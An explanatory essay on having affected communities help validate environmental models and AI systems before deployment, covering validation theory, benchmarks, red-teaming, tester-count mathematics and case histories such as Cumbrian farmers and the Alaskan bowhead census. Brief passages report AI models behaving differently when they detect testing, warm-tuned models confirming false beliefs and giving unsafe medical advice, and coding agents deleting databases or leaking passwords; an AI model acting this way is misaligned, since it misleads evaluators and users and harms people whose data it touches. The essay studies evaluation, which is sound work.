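# Involving affected communities in validating AI systems before deployment

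## Checking a model with the people it affects

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world, used to work out things people cannot easily observe. The models in environmental planning are mostly computer programs. They take in measurements such as rainfall, soil type and land height, apply equations for how water or pollution moves, and estimate, for example, which streets will flood in a heavy storm. An AI system, such as a chatbot or a program that scores loan applications, also contains a model, but its developers train it on large collections of examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Somebody should check that a flood map or loan score is good enough for the job before anyone relies on it, and this check is called validation.

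Most validation is expert evaluation, in which developers, scientists or professional auditors test a model without involving the people its results will affect. For decades, environmental scientists have also asked farmers, fishers or residents to check models of the places they live in. Researchers and some AI organisations now propose that affected communities do similar checks on AI systems before release. Affected communities are people whose lives change because of the outputs of a model or AI system, whether or not they use it themselves.

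### What passing a test means

In the 1990s, modellers argued over whether validation could ever prove a model true. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, held that nobody can show a numerical model of a natural system to be true. Rivers and rock layers have properties that nobody has measured everywhere, so modellers calibrate the model by adjusting the uncertain numbers until its output matches past observations. A common safeguard is to calibrate the model on one part of the record and test it on the rest. But Oreskes and colleagues observed that the model usually matches the held-back part poorly at first, and that modellers then adjust it again, which turns the test into more calibration.

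A model that closely matches observations can still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two mistakes can cancel. Suppose a flood model assumes too much rain and overestimates how much water the drains carry away. It may reproduce last winter's water levels almost exactly. The rainfall error shows once somebody enters the drains' true capacity. Conditions can also change after the test, and input errors too small to matter over a short record can grow in a long forecast. Oreskes and colleagues were certain that many AI models were open to the same doubts as groundwater models.

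Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replied that a model need not be true to be valid. It is valid if it is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. The modeller therefore has to state the purpose, criteria and context in advance, and validate the model again if the context changes. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Rykiel also accepted that good predictions do not show that a model's internal mechanism is right. This weaker sense of validity is the useful one for a flood map or a chatbot, because neither needs to be true in every respect.

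The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) proposed in *Model Evaluation* that a model is adequate for a purpose if using it in a given type of situation is very likely to achieve that purpose. Whether it does so depends jointly on the thing modelled, the user, the way the model is used and the surrounding circumstances. Parker's example is a model that predicts whether the sea will rise above a hazardous level at particular places on the US coast within 48 hours. It might be adequate for forecasters at the National Hurricane Center following their usual method, with no power cuts and a climate like today's, but not for other users or in a warmer climate. In either of those cases, its past successes would be poor evidence of its adequacy. Validation should therefore include evidence about users and circumstances, and people outside the laboratory have some of that evidence.

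### Participatory modelling and its checks

Participatory modelling means building, checking or using a scientific model together with people who live with the problem it describes. *Tools and methods in participatory modeling* (Voinov, Jenni and colleagues, 2018) gives a standard definition that emphasises learning, with participants turning what they know, including what they have never written down, into a shared formal representation of reality. The participants are called "stakeholders", a much broader term than "affected community" because it includes everyone with a stake in the project, even the modellers and researchers. Under this definition, many participatory projects aim to help a group learn or agree, and look for faults in the model only as a side activity, if at all.

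When affected people check a model, they examine its data, its assumptions or its outputs. Rykiel divided validation into the same three parts.

Residents can correct maps and other data that go into a model. Between 2005 and 2007, farmers, residents and three municipalities around Kaggebo Bay in Sweden worked with researchers on models of the nitrogen and phosphorus that run off the land into lakes and the sea. *Use of participatory scenario modelling as platforms in stakeholder dialogues* (Andersson, Jonsson and colleagues, 2010) reports that farmers supplied soil samples and described typical farming practices. Participants also measured water levels, sampled water, checked official databases and noted where they had seen water running over the ground. National models use standardised figures for soil and vegetation, but a plan for one bay needs better ones. Mistakes with data can also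 waste effort. Rykiel mentions modellers who re-analysed a model for two months before they found that they had misread the data and the model was not at fault.

People can also question a model's assumptions, including whether it addresses the right problem, as residents' groups in Sheffield did with a model of the city's air. Andersson and colleagues began a second project, in South Africa's Thukela River basin, with a fixed agenda about climate change. Farmers and officials shifted part of the work towards the ordinary swings in climate they were already coping with. Their influence was limited, however. The modellers were offered local rainfall and temperature data but did not update the older local figures already in the water model.

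Affected people can also judge a model's outputs. Rykiel lists a test called "face validity", in which knowledgeable people say whether the model and its behaviour look reasonable. The test is quick and needs no measurements, but the lack of measurements is also its weakness. A resident who objects to a flood prediction because the street never floods may know something the engineers do not, or may have moved in after the last flood. Rykiel also remarks that some ecological models look reasonable to people mainly because they have been around for a long time.

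None of this shows that participation makes models better. Andersson and colleagues hypothesized that findings are better and more trusted when local people check the data and assumptions. They reported their experience of two projects but did not compare a model that local people had checked with one they had not.

### How developers test an AI system before release

AI testing usually starts with benchmarks, though developers repeat and overlap steps in the process. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare many models on the same work. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls benchmarking the de facto method of AI evaluation. Most benchmarks for generative AI pose one question and score one answer, so they can't measure what a person then does with the answer. Many also cover only English.

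The result is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, calls an "evaluation gap" between tests and real use. In one study it cites, language models tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Relying on past data causes the same problem, but AI models, unlike river models, can also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

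Red-teaming, done after benchmarks or alongside them, means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly in order to find its failures. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy, and follow the practice through Cold War simulations and computer security. They complain that AI companies have narrowed it to attacks on a finished model. In the practice's fuller form, a red team questions a project from the start, including whether the problem needs AI at all.

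Unlike benchmarks, red teams can adapt to the system they are testing, and developers often recruit specialists for them. But a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a team's membership determines which risks get priority.

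Audits are more formal. An auditor from inside or outside the organisation reviews how a system performs and what effects it has, or whether the organisation follows its own rules and outside standards. Some developers add an impact assessment, which sets out the likely effects on people, or a trial in a real workplace. Some write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Then the developer, or the agency that bought the system, decides whether to release it. The checks a system must pass by that point make up its pre-deployment review.

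Affected people could take part at nearly every step, and the three forms of check apply with little change. They could correct benchmark questions or dataset labels. They could object to the developer's definition of harm, or to what the system tries to predict. They could join a red team and judge the answers. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* lists several such roles, from supplying data to sitting on a panel that oversees a system after launch. It also warns that companies often consult users only after largely finishing the design, when it may be too late to change much.

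In *Appendix A* of its framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists members of impacted communities among the people who help design a system, but not among those who build, deploy or monitor it. In practice, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), affected communities are often missing from safety evaluation or have only a token role.

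### Affected people, users, crowdworkers and the public

When a letting agent uses a program to score applicants for rented flats, the agent is the user. An applicant who loses the flat is an affected person, and may never learn that the program exists. NIST also distinguishes end users, who interact with a system for some purpose, from affected people, who "do not necessarily interact" with it. User testing would show whether the agent finds the screen clear, but it could easily miss a rule that penalises everyone who has ever lived in a hostel.

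Crowdworkers are paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling text as offensive or writing prompts that might make a chatbot fail. A company may choose them for their background. Partnership on AI, for example, describes annotators from different regions who label words by local ideas of obscenity. Crowdworkers who aren't chosen this way may have no more at stake in the system than the engineers do.

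Some tests are open to an even wider group, the general public. In late 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise in a NIST programme, and any US resident aged 18 or over could enter the online qualifying round. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the tasks, which included getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice and getting a film guide to reveal spoilers. People with food allergies may well have taken part, but open enrolment does not make an event a test by affected people unless the organisers know who is affected and look at their reports separately. A crowdworker can also be an affected person, for example when the test concerns a stereotype about a minority they belong to.

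### Counting what each group finds

A failure is an output or effect that would count against using the system for its stated purpose. Comparing two groups of testers requires ground truth, an independent measurement that shows which of their reported failures are real. In a hypothetical example, engineers and residents separately check a flood map before a town adopts it. After the next big storm, surveyors measure the water marks on the walls, which serve as the ground truth, and find that the map was wrong about ten streets. The engineers had reported seven streets and were right about six. The residents had reported eight and were right about five, three of which the engineers had also reported.

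| | Streets reported | Confirmed failures | Detection rate | Unique finds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 7 | 6 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| Residents | 8 | 5 | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| Both together | 12 | 8 | 80% | | 4 |

The detection rate is the share of existing failures that a group finds. A unique find is a confirmed failure that only one group reports, and a false alarm is a reported failure that turns out not to be one. The residents did worse than the engineers on detection rate and false alarms, but asking them was still worthwhile because the town would otherwise have missed two more streets. It is harder to tell whether they were the best people to add, since five more engineers might have found the same two streets. A fair comparison gives groups of similar size a similar amount of time.

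AI tests rarely have a physical record to check results against, such as the water marks left by a flood. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, a pharmacist can confirm the error. But if it describes an ethnic group in a way that some members find degrading and others find harmless, no measurement can settle whether it failed, and the choice of who confirms failures partly determines the result. The total number of failures in a chatbot is also unknown. Researchers can count the distinct failures found, but they can't calculate a true detection rate unless they plant known faults or agree on a fixed set of outputs beforehand.

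### Four questions for the evidence

Published cases may overstate what affected people find that experts miss, and understate the false alarms that come with it. Voinov and colleagues reviewed 180 papers on participatory modelling and found none in which a team had switched from one method to another. They suspected that researchers are reluctant to report failures.

Quality and trust do not necessarily rise together, though the Swedish and South African researchers expected them to. A friendly series of meetings could leave people confident in a bad model when an honest check could have made them rightly suspicious of it.

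Both of those projects had limited direct influence on political decisions, even though local farmers had started the Swedish one. Where participants can't change the outcome, their presence may serve mainly to make it look legitimate, which critics call co-optation.

The Swedish project took around 50 meetings over more than two years, and the South African one took ten meetings over two years. An AI company that hopes to release a model next month will not wait that long by choice, and Partnership on AI lists delay, leaks and contradictory advice among the risks that companies see in public engagement. Participants also give up evenings and put in effort that may come to nothing. Testers who rely on a developer for pay and access, and who have signed a confidentiality agreement, are less free to publish what they find.

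## Why affected people might find faults that experts miss

In the hypothetical flood-map example, residents found two wrong streets that the engineers had missed. One reason to expect the same in real tests is that residents know things engineers don't. Another reason is mathematical. A second group that works differently from the first will tend to find different faults, even if it is worse at the job overall.

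### The extended peer community

Scientists usually check one another's work through peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before publication. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, argued that specialists are not enough when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". One of their examples was sea-level rise, since coastal cities would have to start rebuilding long before anyone could be sure how far the water would rise. On such questions, they wanted an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the outcome to help judge the quality of the science. This group is wider than an affected community because it can include journalists, lawyers and pressure groups.

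Funtowicz and Ravetz expected people who live with an environmental problem to be more alert to its symptoms and to look harder at official reassurances. Local people may also know which data fit local conditions. For example, a regulator might accept a town's average level of a poison, although the average can hide short peaks or harm to unusually sensitive people. Local residents were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that doctors had not yet recognised as one illness.

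If affected people and experts make different mistakes, each group can catch some of the other's. Funtowicz and Ravetz answered the objection that affected people know less theory and have something to gain by arguing that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases of their own that they don't notice. That doesn't make affected people right more often, but which group is better overall matters less for catching mistakes.

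The idea was always about more than catching mistakes. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, called the extended peer community "essentially political" and thought the wider theory was approaching obsolescence and needed renewing. People may well have a right to examine a model that affects them even if they find nothing wrong with it, so a developer can't use the political argument to estimate how many failures those people will find.

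### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Britain. Scientists and political leaders called the effects negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including parts of Cumbria in northern England, and said the ban would last about three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992) interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers about the scientists who advised them, and many later writers on local knowledge start from this case.

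The farmers correctly predicted that one experiment would fail. To test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would bind the caesium and keep it out of the grass, scientists spread it on plots and fenced sheep in on them. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open hillsides and would lose condition inside a fence, which would ruin the results. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

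Farmers also saw the flaw in the advice to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. Valley grass is so scarce on a hill farm that the extra lambs would strip it within days, which would harm the next year's lambs too. One official wrongly expected sheep to eat straw.

The scientists' most important mistake was about soil, and the farmers did not find it. The three-week forecast came from studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where plants could still absorb the caesium, so the sheep kept eating it. Scientists worked this out over the next two years, after contamination readings had stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known all along and had warned the government at the time. If they remembered correctly, other experts would have caught the mistake without the farmers' help.

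In a third dispute, which is harder to judge, many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear plant near their farms, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination over roughly the same hills. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes showed it came from Chernobyl. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about 2 to 1 in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about 10 to 1 in old material from Sellafield. Officials later accepted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were therefore right that there was older contamination, and partly right about where it came from. This does not confirm some farmers' further suspicion that the plant had been contaminating the hills ever since it opened.

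Their most useful contribution to that dispute may have been to ask the agriculture ministry for caesium readings taken on the high hills before Chernobyl. The ministry sent figures that did not include any. Without those readings, nobody could properly test the official claim that the hills had been clean.

The farmers' successes all concerned sheep, grass and running a hill farm, and local knowledge helped much less with chemistry. Wynne was trying to explain why the farmers distrusted the scientists and did not count how often each side was wrong. The choice of cases is also a problem because, according to *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* (2000), researchers in this field had come to favour conflicts in which local people turned out to know better.

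### Five stages of an AI evaluation

The closest equivalent for AI is a framework by the computational social scientist J. Nathan Matias and the statistician Megan Price. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (2025), they identify five parts of an evaluation that affected people can improve. Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyses data on human rights violations. HRDAG summarises the five parts in *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*.

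Equipoise comes before testing. People who disagree about a system, or don't know what to do about it, commit to a shared test and agree to accept the result. Measurement is the choice of what to count. A hospital might judge an AI tool by whether it lowers patients' healthcare costs, but costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor, and patients may point this out. Explanation means working out why a system produces its outputs. Inference means drawing conclusions from patterns in data, which can carry an existing bias into predictions. HRDAG's example is a reanalysis of a child-welfare screening tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Interpretation means deciding what the results mean for the people concerned.

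Unlike the other four, equipoise makes people more willing to accept a result without necessarily making the result more accurate. Measurement is where affected people seem most likely to find a failure that experts have missed. If a developer is measuring the wrong thing, more testing of the same kind will make the measurement more precise but won't correct the mistake.

HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* gives an example from Chicago. The city's police department used to publish short summaries of complaints against officers but not the complaints themselves. After a judge ordered their release in 2020, the Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation, recruited hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise some of them. A model trained on the volunteers' categories then sorted the rest. The department had summarised some incidents as something more routine, such as an improper search,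 but the volunteers classed them as sexual assault or rape. An AI system trained on the official summaries would have learned the wrong labels, and testing it against the same summaries would not have revealed the errors.

Factors other than local knowledge could also explain why the volunteers found the assaults. The police had an interest in mild descriptions, and the volunteers were reading the full text. Outside lawyers given the same documents might have found the same assaults. The framework lists places where participation could help but does not measure how much it helps compared with hiring more experts.

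### How many failures a group of testers finds

If each tester independently has a probability λ of finding any given failure, the chance that all n testers miss it is (1−λ)^n. The expected share of failures found is therefore 1−(1−λ)^n, which rises as testers are added.

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) used 11 studies of software interfaces to model how many usability problems, or design features that cause trouble for users, a group of testers would find. On average, a single tester would find 31% of the problems, so five testers would find about 84%. But the share found by a single tester ranged from 12%, for a large office package, to 58%. At 12%, five testers would find only 47% of the problems.

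One of those studies is evidence against the idea that outsiders will find more faults than experts. Three groups evaluated a telephone banking system, each person working alone. On average, non-specialists found 22% of the known problems, usability specialists found 41%, and people who specialised in both usability and that kind of telephone system found 60%. Knowing the subject therefore helped people who were already good at testing. However, the non-specialists weren't chosen because the system affected them, and the problems were general design problems, not failures that depend on somebody's circumstances.

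As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot that advises tenants has 100 failures. Eighty are general, such as arithmetic mistakes, and an expert has a 20% chance of finding each one, while a tenant has a 5% chance. The other 20 depend on the tenant's circumstances, such as advice that would be safe for most tenants but would get someone in a hostel evicted. An expert has a 2% chance of finding each of these, while a tenant has a 20% chance.

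| Testers | General failures found (of 80) | Context-dependent failures found (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 71 | 4 | 75 |
| 8 experts, 2 tenants | 68 | 9 | 77 |
| 5 experts, 5 tenants | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| 10 tenants | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| 15 experts | 77 | 5 | 82 |
| 10 experts, 5 tenants | 73 | 15 | 88 |

For the team of five experts and five tenants, the chance that everyone misses a given general failure is 0.80^5 × 0.95^5, or about 0.25, so the team finds about 75% of the 80 general failures. It finds almost as many failures in total as ten experts would, with about 12 fewer general ones and 10 more that depend on context. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the tenants had made no difference.

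Whether replacing experts with tenants is worthwhile depends on how the failures affect people. A miscalculated rent may be easy to correct, but a mistaken eviction is not. The choice is easier if the developer can afford to add testers rather than replace experts. In this example, adding five tenants to the ten experts brings the total to 88, while adding five more experts would bring it only to 82.

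The advantage comes entirely from the assumed 0.20. If tenants had only a 0.05 chance of finding the context-dependent failures too, the team of five and five would find about 66 failures, fewer than the ten experts. Experiments are needed to show whether affected people have this advantage in a real test.

### Why a different second team helps

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a general version of this result for software. Each fault has a difficulty, which is the probability that a given method of testing misses it. Faults that survive one round of testing are mostly the difficult ones, so a second round of the same method does worse than its average performance would suggest. When two different methods are used, the result depends on whether they find the same faults difficult:

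P(both miss a random fault) = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two methods together miss fewer faults than two unrelated methods with the same average miss rates.

In the tenancy example, a team of five experts misses about 44% of the failures. Adding a second team of five experts reduces this to 25%, rather than the 20% expected if the second team had the same miss rate on whatever the first left behind, because both teams struggle with the same context-dependent failures. Five tenants alone miss 68%, but the five experts and five tenants together miss only 26%, less than the 30% expected from multiplying 44% by 68%. Fisheries researchers have reported a similar gain from pooling what different kinds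 of stakeholder know.

These proofs depend on the testers working separately. A tenant who reads the experts' list before starting will probably look for the same kinds of faults, reducing the benefit. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a method can efficiently find faults that rarely matter while missing the ones that cause most breakdowns.

For usability tests, Nielsen (2000) recommended three or four users from each group when a product has two distinct groups, and three from each when it has more. That could be far too few for an AI system. If each tenant has a 20% chance of finding a given context-dependent failure (λ = 0.20), three tenants would find about half of these failures. If the chance is 5% (λ = 0.05), they would find only 14%.

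### Estimating what both groups missed

Two groups that test separately also provide a rough estimate of how many failures neither has found. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the first group finds n1 failures, the second finds n2, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

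N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose experts find 60 failures and community members find 40, with 20 in common. The community members found a third of the failures the experts found. If they also found a third of all the failures, the total is 120. Together the groups found 80 different failures, so about 40 remain unfound.

The estimate is right only if community members are as likely to find a failure the experts found as one the experts missed. But the argument for involving them is that they are better at finding the ones experts miss. When the groups specialise, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. In the tenancy example, five experts would find about 55.7 failures and five tenants about 31.5, with 13.5 in common. The formula gives about 130 failures, when there are really 100.

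Comparing two teams of experts causes the opposite and more dangerous mistake. Each team finds about 55.7 failures and they share 36.3, which gives an estimated total of about 85. The developer would think about ten failures were left. In fact there would be 25, and 16 of them would be context-dependent failures, which neither team is good at finding. A large overlap between similar testers is therefore weak evidence that a system is nearly free of failures.

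In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The developer runs the system on tasks drawn from its expected use and updates an upper limit on that chance after each task. Testing can stop when the limit falls below a level chosen in advance, such as 1%. Checking the limit repeatedly does not weaken the statistical guarantee, as it would with an ordinary confidence interval.

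However, a judge, either a person or another AI model, still has to identify each failure. If the judge doesn't identify the hostel advice as dangerous, that failure isn't counted. The procedure can also miss failures that affect small groups. If people in hostels account for 0.5% of the chatbot's conversations and it fails in every one, this adds only half a percentage point to the overall chance of an unseen failure, and the developer could stop testing before finding the problem. One remedy would be to run the procedure separately on tasks from each affected community.

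### Better detection or a lower threshold

A group can report more failures because it is better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, or because it needs less evidence before calling something harmful. Psychologists call the first sensitivity and the second a lower threshold. Suppose three groups read the same 100 chatbot answers, 20 of which are truly harmful:

| Group | Harmful answers flagged (of 20) | Harmless answers flagged (of 80) | d′ |
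|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Community group A | 16 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Community group B | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |

Both community groups catch four more harmful answers than the experts. Group A does so by flagging more answers of both kinds, harmful and harmless, and the experts could probably match it if told to report anything doubtful. Group B noticed something in the answers that the experts missed. The last column shows a standard measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers flagged.

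A study that reports only how many harmful answers each group flagged can't show whether one group is better at recognizing harm or just flags answers more readily. It also has to report how many harmless answers each group flagged, or ask people to rate harm on a scale so that researchers can compare the groups at the same threshold.

A lower threshold for flagging answers can be reasonable. If missing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to flag every answer with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would flag only answers with more than a 50% chance. A tenant who could lose a home and an engineer who has to investigate every report might therefore flag different answers even if they agree on the chance of harm. Funtowicz and Ravetz observed that people doing routine statistical work set their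 tolerance for each kind of error at standard values "without reflection", although the burden of proof depends on whose harm a society most wants to prevent.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics*, technology company employees increasingly accept that they shouldn't be the only ones to decide what AI behaviour is acceptable. It may be right to ask affected communities as well, but if a community's own judgement defines what counts as a failure, its members will score well by definition, and the table above can't be used as evidence that they detect failures better.

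### Failures that affected people are badly placed to see

Finding rare failures depends mostly on how many conversations are tested. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. If a hundred residents each try 50 conversations, they have about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. Reaching 95% takes roughly 30,000 conversations. An automated test can run that many, but it will find the failure only if it can recognise the dangerous answer.

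Some failures are invisible to any one person. An applicant who is refused a flat sees only that refusal, which may be reasonable on its own. Discrimination may show up only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, and applicants don't have the records. Similarly, the Cumbrian farmers could not see or smell caesium and had to rely on other people's instruments. Tests before release will also miss harm that takes years to develop, whoever runs them.

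Looking for purely technical faults is another poor use of residents' time. Li and colleagues mention coding agents that leak passwords for other software, delete databases or install malicious packages. The people whose data is in those databases would suffer most from these failures, but being affected doesn't make them better at finding the faults. Some affected parties can't test anything, such as the future generations and other species that Funtowicz and Ravetz included among those with a stake in environmental decisions.

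People can also see a failure and not report it. The farmers rarely voiced their suspicions about Sellafield in public, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there. When they did speak up about the fenced sheep, the scientists took no notice. According to Nielsen and Landauer, user testing finds a problem only if a user runs into it and the experimenter realises it. If developers recorded only half of what tenants noticed, each tenant's chance of finding a given failure would in effect fall from 0.20 to 0.10, and the team of five experts and five tenants would find nine of the 20 context-dependent failures instead of 14.

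## Case histories: whale counts, city air and a flooded town

The scientists in Cumbria ignored the farmers, and nobody counted how often each side was right. In three other disputes, people listened to the locals and tried to check what they said. Researchers in Alaska used underwater microphones to find out whether whales were swimming past unseen, and York's council put up extra air monitors. In Pickering, a small Yorkshire town that often floods, the check had to wait for a storm.

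### Whales under the ice

In June 1977 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, banned Alaska's Iñupiat and Yupik communities from hunting bowhead whales. Commercial whalers had killed more than 19,000 of these whales between 1848 and 1915, and the commission's scientists thought any further hunting might prevent a recovery. *Introduction*, Tillman's 1980 overview of the dispute, gives the figures behind the ban. Villages landed about 10 whales a year from 1945 to 1969 and about 30 a year from 1970 to 1977. In 1977, crews struck 111 whales and landed 29, and nobody knew how many of the others died.

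Each spring, bowheads swim past Point Barrow along a lead, a lane of open water in the sea ice. Government scientists camped on the ice beside it and counted the whales they saw, 352 in 1976 and 327 in 1977. Allowing for the hours when nobody could watch raised these figures to 762 and 715. The commission's scientists then gave a best estimate of 1,300 whales, with a range of 600 to 2,000. That was 7–11% of their estimate of the population before commercial whaling.

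They knew the count was incomplete. Tillman listed whales that might have swum past submerged, taken leads farther offshore or migrated outside the survey period, as well as whales that observers might have counted twice. But one mistaken assumption lasted until 1984. *Observations on the Ice-Breaking and Ice Navigation Behavior of Migrating Bowhead Whales* (George, Clark and colleagues, 1989) explained that the people making the estimates assumed whales could not breathe when the lead was closed and therefore did not migrate past the census site.

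The whalers disagreed because they went where the observers did not. According to Huntington (2000), in *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science*, they travelled over the ice when the lead was closed and crossed the lead by boat to reach the pack ice on the far side, and they saw whales on both kinds of trip. They therefore claimed that whales kept moving under closed ice and that many passed too far out for the observers to see. *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*, a page from North Slope Borough, the local government of northern Alaska, quotes the senior whaling captain Harry Brower Sr. as saying, "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting."

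In a 1980 paper, biologists had already described a bowhead breaking through thick ice to breathe. Whalers had known for centuries that bowheads did this, but the scientists had not worked out what this behavior meant for their whale count.

In 1984 the census team began lowering hydrophones, or underwater microphones, along the edge of the lead. A whale's call reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different moment, and the team used the delays to work out where the whale was, according to North Slope Borough's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census*. That May the lead closed for four days, and the team recorded 8,958 calls, although under the old assumption the sea should have been nearly silent. They located the callers during 31 hours of the closure and found that at least 139 whales had gone by, while the observers on the ice had seen three.

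The lead froze over again in 1985, and George and colleagues watched whales use the tops of their heads to push up through ice 14–18 cm thick, which could carry three men with a snow machine and a loaded sled. The observers often heard a whale breathe a few hundred metres away but never saw it. Statisticians combined the sightings with whale locations worked out from sound in a mark-and-recapture estimate, which suggested that 665 whales had passed in four days. Observers had seen 117 of them, about one in six.

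The whalers' claim about whales far offshore was also right. Researchers checked it by flying out from the coast at right angles, well beyond the observers' view. In *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978–1983*, Krogman, Rugh and colleagues (1989) used aerial surveys to estimate that 80% of the whales passed within 4 km of the ice edge, which is about as far as an observer can see. One whale in five would therefore have been out of sight even with the lead open.

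The estimates rose steeply over the following decades, as Krogman and colleagues, Huntington and North Slope Borough's *Ice-Based Census* report:

| Estimate | Whales | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| IWC scientists, 1977 | 1,300 | |
| Sightings, 1978–83 | 3,674 | Second lookout post and corrections for poor visibility |
| The same sightings plus aerial surveys | Over 4,200 | Whales too far out to see |
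| After acoustic and aerial checks | 6,000–8,000 | Whales under closed ice |
| 2001 | 10,470 | New census |
| 2011 | 16,892 | New census |

Huntington puts the early estimates at 2,000 to 3,000 whales, while the North Slope Borough puts the 1977 figure at fewer than 1,000, which is closer to the raw counts than to the commission's adjusted estimate.

Better counting explains only part of the rise, because the population was also growing. The borough's scientists put the growth at 3.4% a year up to 2001. Working back from the 2001 census at that rate gives about 4,700 whales in 1977, which is about 3.6 times the commission's estimate. The population would then have grown by a factor of about 2.2 by 2001. These figures are rough, but even the low end of the published range for 2001, combined with the high end of the range for the growth rate, would mean about 2,500 whales in 1977, more than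 the top of the commission's range.

The whalers prompted only part of the correction. The figure of 3,674 came from sightings alone. Census scientists had added a second lookout post to learn how many whales the main post missed. This and other corrections nearly tripled the 1977 estimate before anyone allowed for whales under the ice or far offshore. North Slope Borough says that the changes the whalers prompted roughly doubled the estimates, though some of that increase may have come from growth in the whale population.

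The whalers had a strong interest in a higher count, since the IWC had replaced its ban with a quota of 12 whales landed or 18 struck for 1978. They also gained control of the census, which passed from the federal government to their own organisation, the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission, in 1981 and to the borough a year later. The borough still describes maintaining the quota as one of its main goals. But the hydrophones that confirmed the whalers' claim would have disproved it just as readily had it been false, and scientists from outside universities worked on the recordings. The IWC accepted the corrections and raised the quota. Alaskan hunters and biologists later founded the Alaska Beluga Whale Committee, partly to avoid another sudden ban.

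### Air in Sheffield, Bristol and York

British councils began to model city air in the 1990s because they couldn't measure it on every street. They combined readings from a limited number of monitors with traffic surveys, factory emissions and weather records to estimate pollution everywhere else. New laws then required councils to find the places where pollution would exceed national limits, declare each one an Air Quality Management Area, and draw up a plan to clean the air there.

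In 1997 and 1998, researchers discussed Sheffield's air-quality model with two residents' groups and with traffic campaigners, small businesses, environmentalists and public health professionals. *Participatory Modelling and the Local Governance of the Politics of UK Air* (Yearley, Cinderby and colleagues, 2003) describes three criticisms that participants raised. One was that the model's detailed maps rested on too few measurements. Cyclists knew how bad the air was in bus lanes, and pedestrians knew which parts of the city smelled of fumes.

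They also objected to the model's assumptions. It assumed that factories discharged as much as their permits allowed, but residents believed that factories often broke the limits, especially during cleaning and repairs, and some cited factory workers' accounts. A yearly average would also hide a large discharge on a single day. The model used emissions from an average car and an average bus, but people suspected that older, dirtier vehicles were more common in poor districts. If so, the model would underestimate pollution there.

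The third criticism was about the council. Many people expected officials to ignore the model whenever it was politically inconvenient, for example if it hindered economic development. A few suspected that staff enjoyed perfecting their model more than acting on it.

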